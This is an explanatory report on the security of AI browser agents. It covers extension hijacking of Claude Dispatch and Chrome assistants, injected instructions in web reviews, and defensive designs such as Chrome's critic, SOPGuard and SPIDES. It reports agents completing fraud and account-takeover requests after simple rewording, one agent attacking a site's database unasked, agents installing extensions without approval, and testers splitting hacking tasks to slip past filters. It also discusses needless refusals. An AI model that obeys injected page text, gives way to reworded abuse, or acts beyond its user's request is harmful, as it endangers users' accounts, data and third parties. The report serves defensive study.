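Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published on November 4, 2026, describes how this worked against Claude Dispatch. Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. An extension able to control the claude.ai website could send tasks the same way. Claude at first hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, but installed it after the researchers, posing as the user, reassured it. The package opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that an outsider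 can run programs on a machine.

Dispatch displayed its approval requests on the web page that the extension controlled, and the researchers' code pressed the buttons. A confirmation request protects against an extension only if it appears somewhere the extension can't reach, such as a window that belongs to the browser itself or to the operating system.

An extension on someone's home computer could also send commands to their work laptop if both were signed in to the same Claude account. An employer that carefully controlled the extensions on its own machines would still have been exposed.

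Weizman reported the flaw on May 14. Anthropic acknowledged it as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October, but in November Weizman described the retirement as still under way. Retiring Dispatch removes this route, but Weizman says Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack because they also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. He argues that a signed-in web session does not prove that the user gave a command. His company sells protection against this kind of attack, but his argument is hard to dispute because the user gave no command in the demonstration.

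### A bug, or the way browsers treat extensions?

BragJack and ShadowPrompt both worked because software treated the address a command came from as proof of who had sent it. Neither attack required a model to treat a web page's instructions as its user's, and an ordinary patch was enough in Chrome and Edge.

Anthropic repaired ShadowPrompt by reducing the trusted addresses to one, which keeps out other websites. But the problem can return if another extension can change the page at that address. The extension's commands would then pass the check, which verifies the address a command comes from but not whether an extension inserted it.

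LayerX found that any extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude in Chrome instructions and use it to extract information. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the flaw and would fix it in the next version. LayerX says the fix was only partial and the attack could still work. *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that another security company, Manifold Security, said in July 2026 that a simple bypass remained after it had alerted Anthropic several times. These accounts come from the companies that found the problems, but two companies describing the same weakness makes it more likely that the underlying cause was still there.

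Anthropic is in a harder position than Google or Microsoft because it makes an extension rather than the browser. A browser maker can let extensions change a page in an ordinary tab but forbid it in the assistant's panel, and Perplexity and Opera could do this too. Anthropic can't, because the browser decides what other extensions may do to Anthropic's website. Anthropic could move the controls into its extension's own pages, since browsers normally keep one extension from interfering with another, as Unit 42 explains. But then the website could no longer direct the agent, and people use features such as Dispatch because they can start a task from somewhere else.

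Browser makers could reduce the risk for everyone by blocking extensions on the few pages that can command an assistant. Removing the general permission to change pages would be a poor solution, because ad blockers and many other useful extensions depend on it. That permission was less dangerous when a web page could do little outside its own tab. If a page can direct an agent or open files, an extension that can change the page can do so too.

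BragJack is best described as a set of software flaws that share a design weakness. Vendors can patch each product, but they are likely to repeat the mistake whenever they connect a web page to a more powerful assistant. Trail of Bits similarly blamed inadequate isolation for attacks that start from web pages. It compared them with cross-site scripting and related attacks, which web developers spent years building defences against. The comparison suggests that better isolation could prevent many of these attacks even if models go on confusing instructions with information.

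### "The user has to install it first"

BragJack and the Gemini panel flaw both require the victim to install a malicious extension first, and people who consider extension attacks a minor problem point to this requirement. ShadowPrompt needed no malicious extension, because any website could start the attack and the only extension involved was Claude's own.

The argument has some merit. An extension with permission to change every page can already read the user's mail in an open tab and act in signed-in accounts, as Weizman acknowledges. Taking control of the agent in Edge mainly gives it a more convenient way to do similar things. In Chrome and Comet, however, it gained access to local files, which its permissions would never have given it. This difference may partly explain why the Edge flaw is rated 4.2 out of 10, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the Chrome flaw 8.8.

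The argument is weakest for the flaw LayerX found. An extension with no special permissions can normally do very little, so a user might reasonably consider it safe to install. If the extension can use the capabilities of Claude in Chrome, the user can no longer judge how much harm it can do from the permissions shown at installation.

Getting a malicious extension installed is also easier than it sounds. Unit 42 notes that many people may install one before the store removes it, and that criminals have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent malicious updates to existing users. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes an extension with more than 6 million users that collected their conversations with ten AI models. It also reports that a group known as ShadyPanda spent seven years publishing legitimate extensions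 and building a following. The group then added malicious code through updates, so a user who checked one of these extensions carefully at installation would have found nothing wrong.

*Sneaky malware can force rogue extensions onto Chrome and Edge* (Cubbins, 2026) describes malware that installs extensions in these browsers without the user's consent. This is a weaker reply to the argument, because malware already on the computer may be able to steal files without an AI assistant.

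AI browser assistants can also install the extension themselves. Microsoft investigated extensions that imitated popular AI tools and found that, in some cases, agentic browsers had downloaded them without the user's explicit approval, apparently because their names and descriptions were so convincing.

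## When the user is the attacker: harmful requests and refusals

Some attackers are the assistant's own users, so they don't have to pose as the user the way an extension that hijacks the assistant does. They want the assistant to defraud a shop or break into someone's account. Confirmation requests don't stop them, but the vendor knows which account sent the request and can restrict or close that account.

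### Five agents and 89 requests

In October 2025, hCaptcha, a company that makes captchas, asked five AI agents to carry out 20 common kinds of online abuse, including account takeover and payment fraud (*Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors*, 2025). The testers first made each request in plain English, then reworded it if the agent refused, and finally tried a very basic jailbreak. They left out cases that didn't apply to a product.

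| Agent | Cases | Completed | Never gave in | Gave in after one or more retries | Lacked a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Manus AI | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The agents completed 81 of the 89 cases (91%), and only two refusals held, both by Comet. Atlas, Gemini and Comet each refused five other requests at first. These initial refusals might deter someone acting on impulse, but a professional fraudster can easily spend a minute rewording a request. In one case, Comet also attacked a site's database without being asked.

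These counts are rough. hCaptcha defines the last column as tasks the agent failed to finish only because it lacked a function, yet it lists three for Claude, which completed all 18 tasks. It doesn't report repeated runs and included no harmless requests to check for needless refusals. Some cases were fairly mild, such as typing swear words into a complaint form. Of the agents tested, only Atlas and Comet were browser assistants. The Claude and Gemini agents were developer tools, so the results don't directly measure Claude in Chrome or Gemini in Chrome.

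hCaptcha sells a service that detects browser agents, and its report ends by promoting it. Wolffarth (2025), in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, presented the same findings as head of the company's enterprise business. This is a good reason to discount the claim that "all agents are equally irresponsible", which hCaptcha's own table doesn't support. The individual failures are harder to dismiss.

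These findings are now out of date, since OpenAI has shut down Atlas and the other vendors have newer models. But hCaptcha's observation that agents usually failed to do harm because they lacked a feature is still relevant. That protection disappears as soon as the vendor adds the feature, as OpenAI has since done with file downloads.

### The same words, with the power to act

A chatbot asked how to reset a password will give roughly the same answer as the site's help page. An agent given the same request may reset the password itself, which is a break-in if the account belongs to someone else. An attacker and the account's owner may word the request identically, and the model usually can't check who owns the account. In hCaptcha's test, Atlas began to cooperate with one such request once the tester claimed approval. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser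 safeguards for vetted users, accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

An agent can also do work that a chatbot leaves to the user. A chatbot that writes one flattering product review does little harm, because the user still has to open accounts and post copies by hand. An agent can open the accounts and post the copies itself. The harm then comes mostly from repetition, which a filter that reads one request or one page at a time will miss.

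Anthropic's tests of influence operations (campaigns that disguise who is behind a message) include requests that look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing text. In one case the model helped write messages for a social media campaign but refused to produce a posting schedule or fake account histories, which would have made the accounts look like independent people. Refusing those parts seems right, since the messages were legitimate and the deception lay in how the user planned to post them.

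hCaptcha wants vendors to prohibit some actions outright, including resetting other people's passwords and trying long series of discount codes. A limit on attempts suits this approach well, because ordinary code can count them without judging anyone's intentions, and a clever story can't change the count. A ban on resetting other people's passwords is harder to enforce. The code can't see who owns the account either, and some people, such as office IT staff, reset other people's passwords as part of their job.

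### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic tests its models on 112 harmful tasks that involve operating a computer. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, the creation and spread of harmful content, and large-scale abuse. It also tests its coding agent on 61 malicious prompts and 61 that the agent should help with, running each ten times. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

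| Model | Harmful computer tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.71% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 16 of the 112 computer tasks, and Opus 5 failed to refuse 7. Opus 5 was the best of the four models at refusing these tasks but the worst at refusing malicious coding requests, so a good score in one setting is a poor guide to performance in the other. In the coding test, Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and fulfilled more of the permitted ones, which shows that stricter models need not be less useful. The computer test included no permitted tasks, so Opus 5 may have been better at recognising harm there or just more suspicious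 in general.

Progress probably explains some of the difference between these rates and hCaptcha's, where Claude refused nothing, but the difference doesn't show that the problem is mostly fixed. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports that refusals of malicious computer use had already reached 87% before Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, raised the rate to 94%. A rise from nothing to 87% within months would be surprising, and it seems likelier that Anthropic's tasks are more blatant than hCaptcha's. Anthropic also doesn't describe rewording any refused requests in this test, whereas hCaptcha's testers overcame most of the refusals they met that way.

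OpenAI's agent tests judge a model's actions as well as its final reply, which makes sense because an agent can refuse after doing the damage. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful agent requests, such as help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. It also found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. People or programs had worded these requests to get past a refusal, so the 91.5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's rates for plain requests.

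OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The most recent public figures of this kind for Google's agent appear to be hCaptcha's.

### What standing instructions add

The vendor's standing instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single harmful requests in seven languages, both without standing instructions and with the ones it uses on its chat site, claude.ai. With them, the share of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. In many of the failures, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. Anthropic graded strictly, counting these responses as harmful even when they discouraged the user.

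The instructions also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%. If one sensitive request in a hundred is harmful, then among a million such requests the instructions would prevent about 490 harmful responses and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or about seven for each harmful response prevented. That is probably worthwhile for serious harms, but less clearly so for minor ones. Anthropic did not run this test in Claude in Chrome, so its rates could be better or worse.

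Longer conversations are harder for models to handle safely. Anthropic tests this by having another model play a user who gradually steers towards a harmful goal, and counts a conversation as a success only if the tested model behaves well throughout. On child safety, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 84% of conversations without the standing instructions and 100% with them. The instructions don't help everywhere. On election integrity, the success rate was 90% without them and 88% with them, a difference within the margin of error.

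Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat easier than Mythos 5 to persuade with an academic or historical pretext. It handled one fictional request well. When asked for a novel scene with a deceptive phone call about polling places, it wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would have worked just as well outside the novel. The assistants tricked by BioShocking failed to distinguish between fiction and content that also works outside it.

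If an attacker gets n attempts in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This stricter scoring better measures resistance to a determined user, who needs only one success and can start a new conversation after each failure.

### Testing the filter against hacking

Fable 5.1's classifiers for hacking requests work in two stages. Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the outputs of both determine whether to block the exchange.

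Anthropic tests these safeguards with an automated attacker, a model without safety training that plays the role of a human red teamer. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told when the filter blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Software checks whether the attacker reached its goal, such as stealing data from a test machine. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

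Outside testers at Trajectory Labs also failed to get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. They spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. They reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without telling the model what the pieces were for. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

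Anthropic expects weaker models to produce comparable results unaided, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution small. Splitting a task into pieces is still a problem for any filter that checks requests. Anthropic's policy allows each of the pieces used here, so a stricter classifier could have stopped them only by also blocking legitimate work. Someone misusing a browser assistant could split a task the same way, and if they used products from different vendors, no single vendor would see the whole task.

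These results cover hacking, but hCaptcha mostly tested other kinds of abuse. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, captcha solving, evasion of bot detection or automated purchasing. It says separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful. The robustness tests are therefore weak evidence of safety against everyday browser abuse.

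### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government placed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was, and proposes one that the company was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

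The draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has four criteria:

| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Available tools can already do as much | The output matches or greatly speeds up an expert |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
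| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic adds the scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

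*Redeploying Fable 5* commits Anthropic to a specific response only for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. For these, Anthropic will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also planned to have a team monitor reports around the clock and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks, so an outside researcher who reports a medium-severity one can't tell from the post how soon to expect a fix.

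A jailbreak's rating depends on the date, because the scale compares it with whatever else is available. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today. Amazon's bypass would probably also rate very low, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had just lost more than two weeks of sales over that bypass, so it had an obvious interest in a scale that would rate it as minor. Measuring what an attacker gains is still sensible, though, and government testers who examined the safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

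The scale would fit browser abuse poorly. An assistant that tests stolen card numbers does nothing for a criminal that a simple script couldn't do, so its capability gain might be zero and the scoring would end there. The harm here comes from how easily anyone can repeat the act, and perhaps from the assistant looking like an ordinary customer. Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, and a version for agents would need to count the labour they save.

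### What a wider margin costs

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, calling these requests its safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests within that margin rather than dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

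Safeguards also lower benchmark scores. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards reacting to tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. For the 5.2 models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks. The safeguards may now lower scores less, though the two tests may not be comparable.

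After the handover to an older model, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one and, in a browser, one from a model that is easier to hijack.

Vendors can narrow their safety margins as their classifiers improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still blocked work such as virology. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in Anthropic's own coverage test for hacking and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's. They still blocked more of it than Opus 5's because Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards, but that does little for a developer whose everyday debugging triggers the filter.

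## Gemini in Chrome and designs that limit the damage of a bypass

A stricter filter still misses some attacks, and it blocks more harmless work. Google designed its Chrome agent assuming that some hostile text will reach the model and fool it, so Google also limits what the agent can do afterwards. Researchers proposed two stricter designs of this kind in 2026.

### The case for limiting consequences

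In the December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre where he called the model a confusable deputy, David C argued that if nobody can stop a model from confusing instructions with information, developers have to reduce the damage instead. They should assume that an attacker who fools the model can directly use every tool it controls. They should put most of their effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits the system's actions whatever the model outputs, and less into keeping hostile text away from the model.

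He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't forward the rest of the mailbox. But the rule would also stop a shopping agent from buying anything once it had read strangers' reviews, which appear on many product pages.

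David C writes that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

### A T-shirt order in Chrome

Parker published Google's design on December 8, 2025, the same day as David C's post. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Parker calls the planner, the main model that chooses each step, "inherently vulnerable" because it reads web pages. Google trains the planner on known attacks and marks page text so that the planner prioritizes the user's instructions, and the remaining layers are there in case these measures fail.

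Parker illustrates the design with someone shopping for T-shirts. Suppose the user asks for a plain blue one in medium, and the planner proposes opening a clothing shop's site. Before Chrome opens it, a separate gating model checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The gating model never receives untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't pass instructions to it directly. If the gating model approves the site, Chrome adds the shop's origin to a list for this task.

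The full design has two such lists, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent can only read sites on one list, but it can also click and type on sites on the other. A page of fabric advice could be read-only, while the shop needs both permissions. Ordinary code also checks any web address the planner generates and allows only known public ones, because an attacker could use an invented address to send out private data.

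The shop's page contains the product, customer reviews and an advertisement in an iframe, a frame that displays another site's content. The advertiser's origin isn't on either list, so under the full design Chrome doesn't pass the advertisement to the planner. The reviews belong to the shop's origin, so the planner reads them. Meanwhile, the injection classifier checks the page and flags nothing.

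The planner now proposes adding the shirt to the cart. Google's User Alignment Critic, the second model that checks actions without reading the page, compares a description of this click with the user's goal and approves the click. When the critic rejects an action, it sends the planner the reason so that the planner can try something else. After repeated rejections, the planner can hand the task back to the user.

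If the shop requires a login, Chrome asks the user before signing in with Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored password. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase. The user can follow each step in a work log and take over at any time. If the task led to a bank or medical site, Chrome would also ask for confirmation, based on a fixed list of sensitive sites.

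Suppose one of the reviews contains instructions for the agent to open the user's mail and write to a stranger, and the classifier misses them and the planner follows them. The mail site is unrelated to buying a shirt, so the gating model should keep it off the list. The critic should veto the message for the same reason, and sending it should also trigger a confirmation.

A fake review that steers the agent to an overpriced shirt is harder to stop, because the agent stays on the shop's site and adds a shirt to the cart, as the user asked. The critic can't detect that the review caused the planner to pick this shirt. The user may notice the price on the payment page, so the final confirmation is more useful here than the earlier layers.

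### Code, judgement and missing figures

Both the gating model and the critic rely on judgement. Google keeps hostile pages from reaching them directly, but they check proposals from a planner that has read those pages, so an attacker can try to make the planner propose something that looks relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google hasn't explained how it determines relevance or how well that decision holds up against malicious input. The list of sensitive sites and the check on addresses are closer to what David C recommends.

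Google also left part of the design out of the first version. Parker wrote that this version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August update for companies, describes limiting the agent to relevant sites but doesn't mention whether Chrome now has the read-only list.

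The update makes stronger claims than Parker's post. According to Berschadski, the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly" and Chrome requires approval before any high-stakes action. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases and messages, and that Google was still working on edge cases. Parker's version is probably safer to rely on, since Berschadski manages the edition of Chrome that Google sells to businesses. The update also describes some useful additions. Chrome's history now labels pages that the agent opened in the background, and an employee's agent can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export.

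Google tests the agent against automatically generated malicious sites and judges each change by the attack success rate, but neither post gives that rate. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much Google's safeguards add to Gemini, though they can make a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's add to its model.

The outside evidence is mixed. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) writes that the model's safety training is the main protection in agentic browsers, including Chrome, which ignores most of what Parker describes. But Notebookcheck reported in August that Zenity, the company Bargury co-founded, got past a block in Gemini in Chrome and made the agent delete live servers in a cloud account. Notebookcheck doesn't explain how the critic and the site limits responded, so it's unclear whether they failed or the deletion looked like part of the task. The layers also check only what the agent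 does, so they didn't protect against a flaw Unit 42 found in the Gemini panel, which let an extension use the panel's powers directly.

Google has kept expanding the agent's access. In July 2026 it connected Gemini Spark, another of its assistants, to Chrome, where Spark can use the customer's signed-in accounts and saved credentials with permission (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*).

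### The rule that keeps websites apart

Google's site lists extend the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps a script on one site from reading another site's data. Browsers have applied this rule since 1995 and require the two origins to match exactly. Two product pages on a shop's website normally have the same origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the site don't, because their protocols differ.

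The policy restricts scripts but not users, so a user can choose to copy an order number from the shop into an email. An AI browser assistant can move data between sites in much the same way, but it may be following instructions on a web page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested what seven products would let an assistant reach and do if an injection hijacked it. They did not try to develop sophisticated injections. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results in April.

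| Product | Read content embedded from another site | Typed into pages for the user | Data theft between sites | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated | Declined the report |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Conditions present | Acknowledged |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Conditions present | None |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | Conditions present | Declined the report |
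| Copilot in Edge | No | No | Conditions not found | Acknowledged |
| Brave Leo | No | No | Conditions not found | Acknowledged |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | Conditions not found | None |

The University of Washington researchers counted the first four products in the table as vulnerable, but completed an attack on only one, Atlas. In the other three, the assistant could read another site's content and type it into a page, but the researchers had no working injection to make it do so.

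The attack on Atlas let a page steal content from a site embedded in it, and let an embedded frame steal content from the page around it. The second case is more worrying because an advertisement could steal from the page that displays it. Sites with private data usually prevent untrusted sites from embedding them, which makes the first case less useful to an attacker.

OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection. The objection has some basis, because in the study's basic injection test the user told the agent to do what the page said. Atlas complied, and the other three refused. But OpenAI itself expects some injections to succeed, so it still matters what the agent can reach when one does.

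The researchers also warned that a hijacked assistant could submit a form on another site as the user. They considered this especially serious for Claude in Chrome, which can run its own scripts in any page. They demonstrated this ability by instructing Claude themselves. False information could also enter an assistant's memory on one site and reappear on another. Comet combined facts from several of the test pages when the researchers asked about them later. A fake bank's phone number could resurface this way, even when the assistant can no longer identify its source.

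The four riskiest products were also the most capable, and Firefox AI Mode, the least risky, could do the least. This makes the comparison less useful as buying advice. It is also partly out of date, because OpenAI has closed Atlas and Microsoft has given Copilot in Edge the ability to act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner still made a sensible distinction between products that can't do something and products whose models merely refuse to, though they couldn't always tell from their tests which was the case.

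### SOPGuard: asking before data changes sites

Wang and colleagues found leaks in every agentic browser they tested. Atlas, for example, leaked the targeted data in 99 of 150 runs when the second site contained planted instructions. The team also built a defence called SOPGuard.

SOPGuard labels data with the site it came from. When the assistant writes new text, the text inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Before the assistant types text x into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's set of origins, O(x), with the page's own origin, p. It interrupts if

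**O(x) contains any origin other than p**

and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer. For example, if the assistant combines a price from a shop with a delivery address from the user's mail, the result has two labels. Typing it into the shop's order form triggers a question, because one of the labels is the mail site's.

Labeling every new text with every site the assistant has visited would be safest but would cause constant false alarms, so Wang and colleagues have the assistant's own model identify which sources it used. They scored its answers against human labels by dividing the number of origins that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 out of 1 with data from up to ten sites, and a smaller model did worse.

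SOPGuard is intended to guarantee that data never moves from one site to another without the user's approval. Wang and colleagues added it to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. Before that, planted instructions had caused BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 to leak data in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. SOPGuard reduced the rate to zero throughout the benchmark, including in the cases where the browser had leaked data without any attacker.

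Task completion did not change by a statistically significant amount on any of four sets of tasks. On Mind2Web, an existing set of web tasks, the score with GPT-5.4 went from 0.328 to 0.324. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the extra model calls cost money.

The guarantee still depends on a model labelling the text correctly. Wang and colleagues tested attacks designed to make the model label stolen data as coming from the current page. These attacks succeeded only slightly more often than the original attacks and took many more attempts, but the researchers acknowledge that better ones may exist. Another option is to detect hostile pages, but none of the five detectors they tried had both few misses and few false alarms.

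SOPGuard also leaves a large gap by design, because it does not stop attacks that stay within one site. For example, a planted comment could make the assistant post the user's account details publicly on the same site, or a review could prompt an unwanted purchase.

### SPIDES: tracking who wrote what

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that the same-origin policy is the wrong rule for assistants. It allows attacks within a site and hinders legitimate tasks that span several, such as collecting laptop specifications from three shops into one document. Their design, from Microsoft and two European research institutes, tracks information flow by labelling individual parts of a page.

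Each part has two labels. One records whether the site's operator vouches for the content, and the other lists who may read it. On a shop's page, the price is trusted and public, a customer's review is untrusted and public, and the user's saved card is trusted but readable only by the user and the shop. Only the operator knows which labels apply, so SPIDES relies on operators to add them. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

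The main model receives the price as usual, but the review and the card number appear as placeholders. It can send the review to a second model that has no tools, for instance to get a summary, which also appears as a placeholder. The main model can also request the review's text, but SPIDES then permanently marks the whole session as influenced by untrusted content.

Ordinary code then applies two tests before each action:

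- **Trusted action:** no untrusted content has influenced the session or the details of the action.
- **Permitted flow:** the receiving site is on the reader list of all the data involved.

Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted site must pass the first test, because the user may have an account there. Filling in a field without submitting it, or acting on an untrusted site, must pass only one of the two tests. If an action fails its check, SPIDES asks the user. This is close to the rule that David C passed on, because an assistant that has read a stranger's text can no longer act in the user's accounts without asking.

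The guarantee holds whichever model the assistant uses, provided the labels and the list of trusted sites are correct. Without the user's approval, an attacker's text can't cause a consequential action or send private data to a site that shouldn't have it. The guarantee doesn't cover the assistant's own mistakes. If no untrusted text is involved, SPIDES lets private data go to any site, even in cases where SOPGuard would stop and ask the user.

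Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 imitation websites with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictated the model's output whenever it had read hostile text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. The comparison disadvantages SOPGuard because it includes attacks within a single site, which SOPGuard was never meant to stop, but it does show how much SOPGuard relies on the model's own resistance.

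With SPIDES, the assistant completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. Three of the five models completed more with no defence or with SOPGuard, and the other two did best with SPIDES. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of these two, partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from it. When the model could read these, the vendor's own safety classifiers blocked some harmless tasks.

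Labelling is the main obstacle to using SPIDES on the real web. The researchers labelled their imitation sites themselves, and they compare the work to adding the accessibility information that many sites already provide. The comparison seems optimistic, because a shop has little to gain from labelling its reviews for other companies' assistants. SPIDES also favours convenience over safety by treating any unlabelled part of a trusted site as trusted and public. If a shop doesn't label its reviews, every reviewer gets the same authority as the site's operator. Chrome's gating model is easier to fool than a label, but it works on existing websites without requiring them to add labels.

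### How many questions will a user read?

All three designs fall back on asking the user, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that this works. They cite usability studies from 2007 to 2010 which found that people often failed to notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent prompts fatigued users and led them into less secure habits.

SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and SOPGuard needed 0.22. Someone who gave an assistant 20 such tasks a day would face about 37 approval requests with SPIDES and 4 with SOPGuard. The test tasks may be more demanding than everyday ones. The researchers also assumed that users always recognise an unsafe request. If real users approve some attacks out of habit, the attack success rate in practice won't be zero.

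SPIDES does better when every design has to meet the same standard. Zverev and colleagues extended SOPGuard to also ask about the attacks it normally ignores, and counted the tasks each design could finish with a limited number of approvals. SPIDES generally finished the most when the limit was low. All of these designs must ask many questions to provide strong protection, but SPIDES asks fewer unnecessary ones.

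The content of a confirmation prompt also matters. SOPGuard's prompt names the two sites involved, so a user posting on a forum has a fair chance of noticing that the data comes from their bank. Chrome mostly prompts users before actions they already treat as decisions, such as paying or signing in. This limits the number of prompts but leaves smaller actions to the critic.

In May 2026, researchers at the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab and elsewhere proposed another remedy. They studied how people decide whether to give an agent access to data, and trained a model to predict those decisions so that the agent could ask less often. This could spare users many pointless questions, but a wrong prediction would let an attack through without anyone reviewing it. The predictions would therefore be safest for actions the user can easily undo.

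## How bypasses are reported, rewarded and tracked

Outside researchers found most of the bypasses that vendors have patched, though OpenAI found some of the attacks on Atlas through its own testing. A researcher usually tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a waiting period, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. It developed around ordinary software flaws, which work the same way every time and which a vendor can fix with a numbered update. It works poorly for an attack that succeeds only some of the time and that the vendor fixes by retraining a model.

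### From finder to fix

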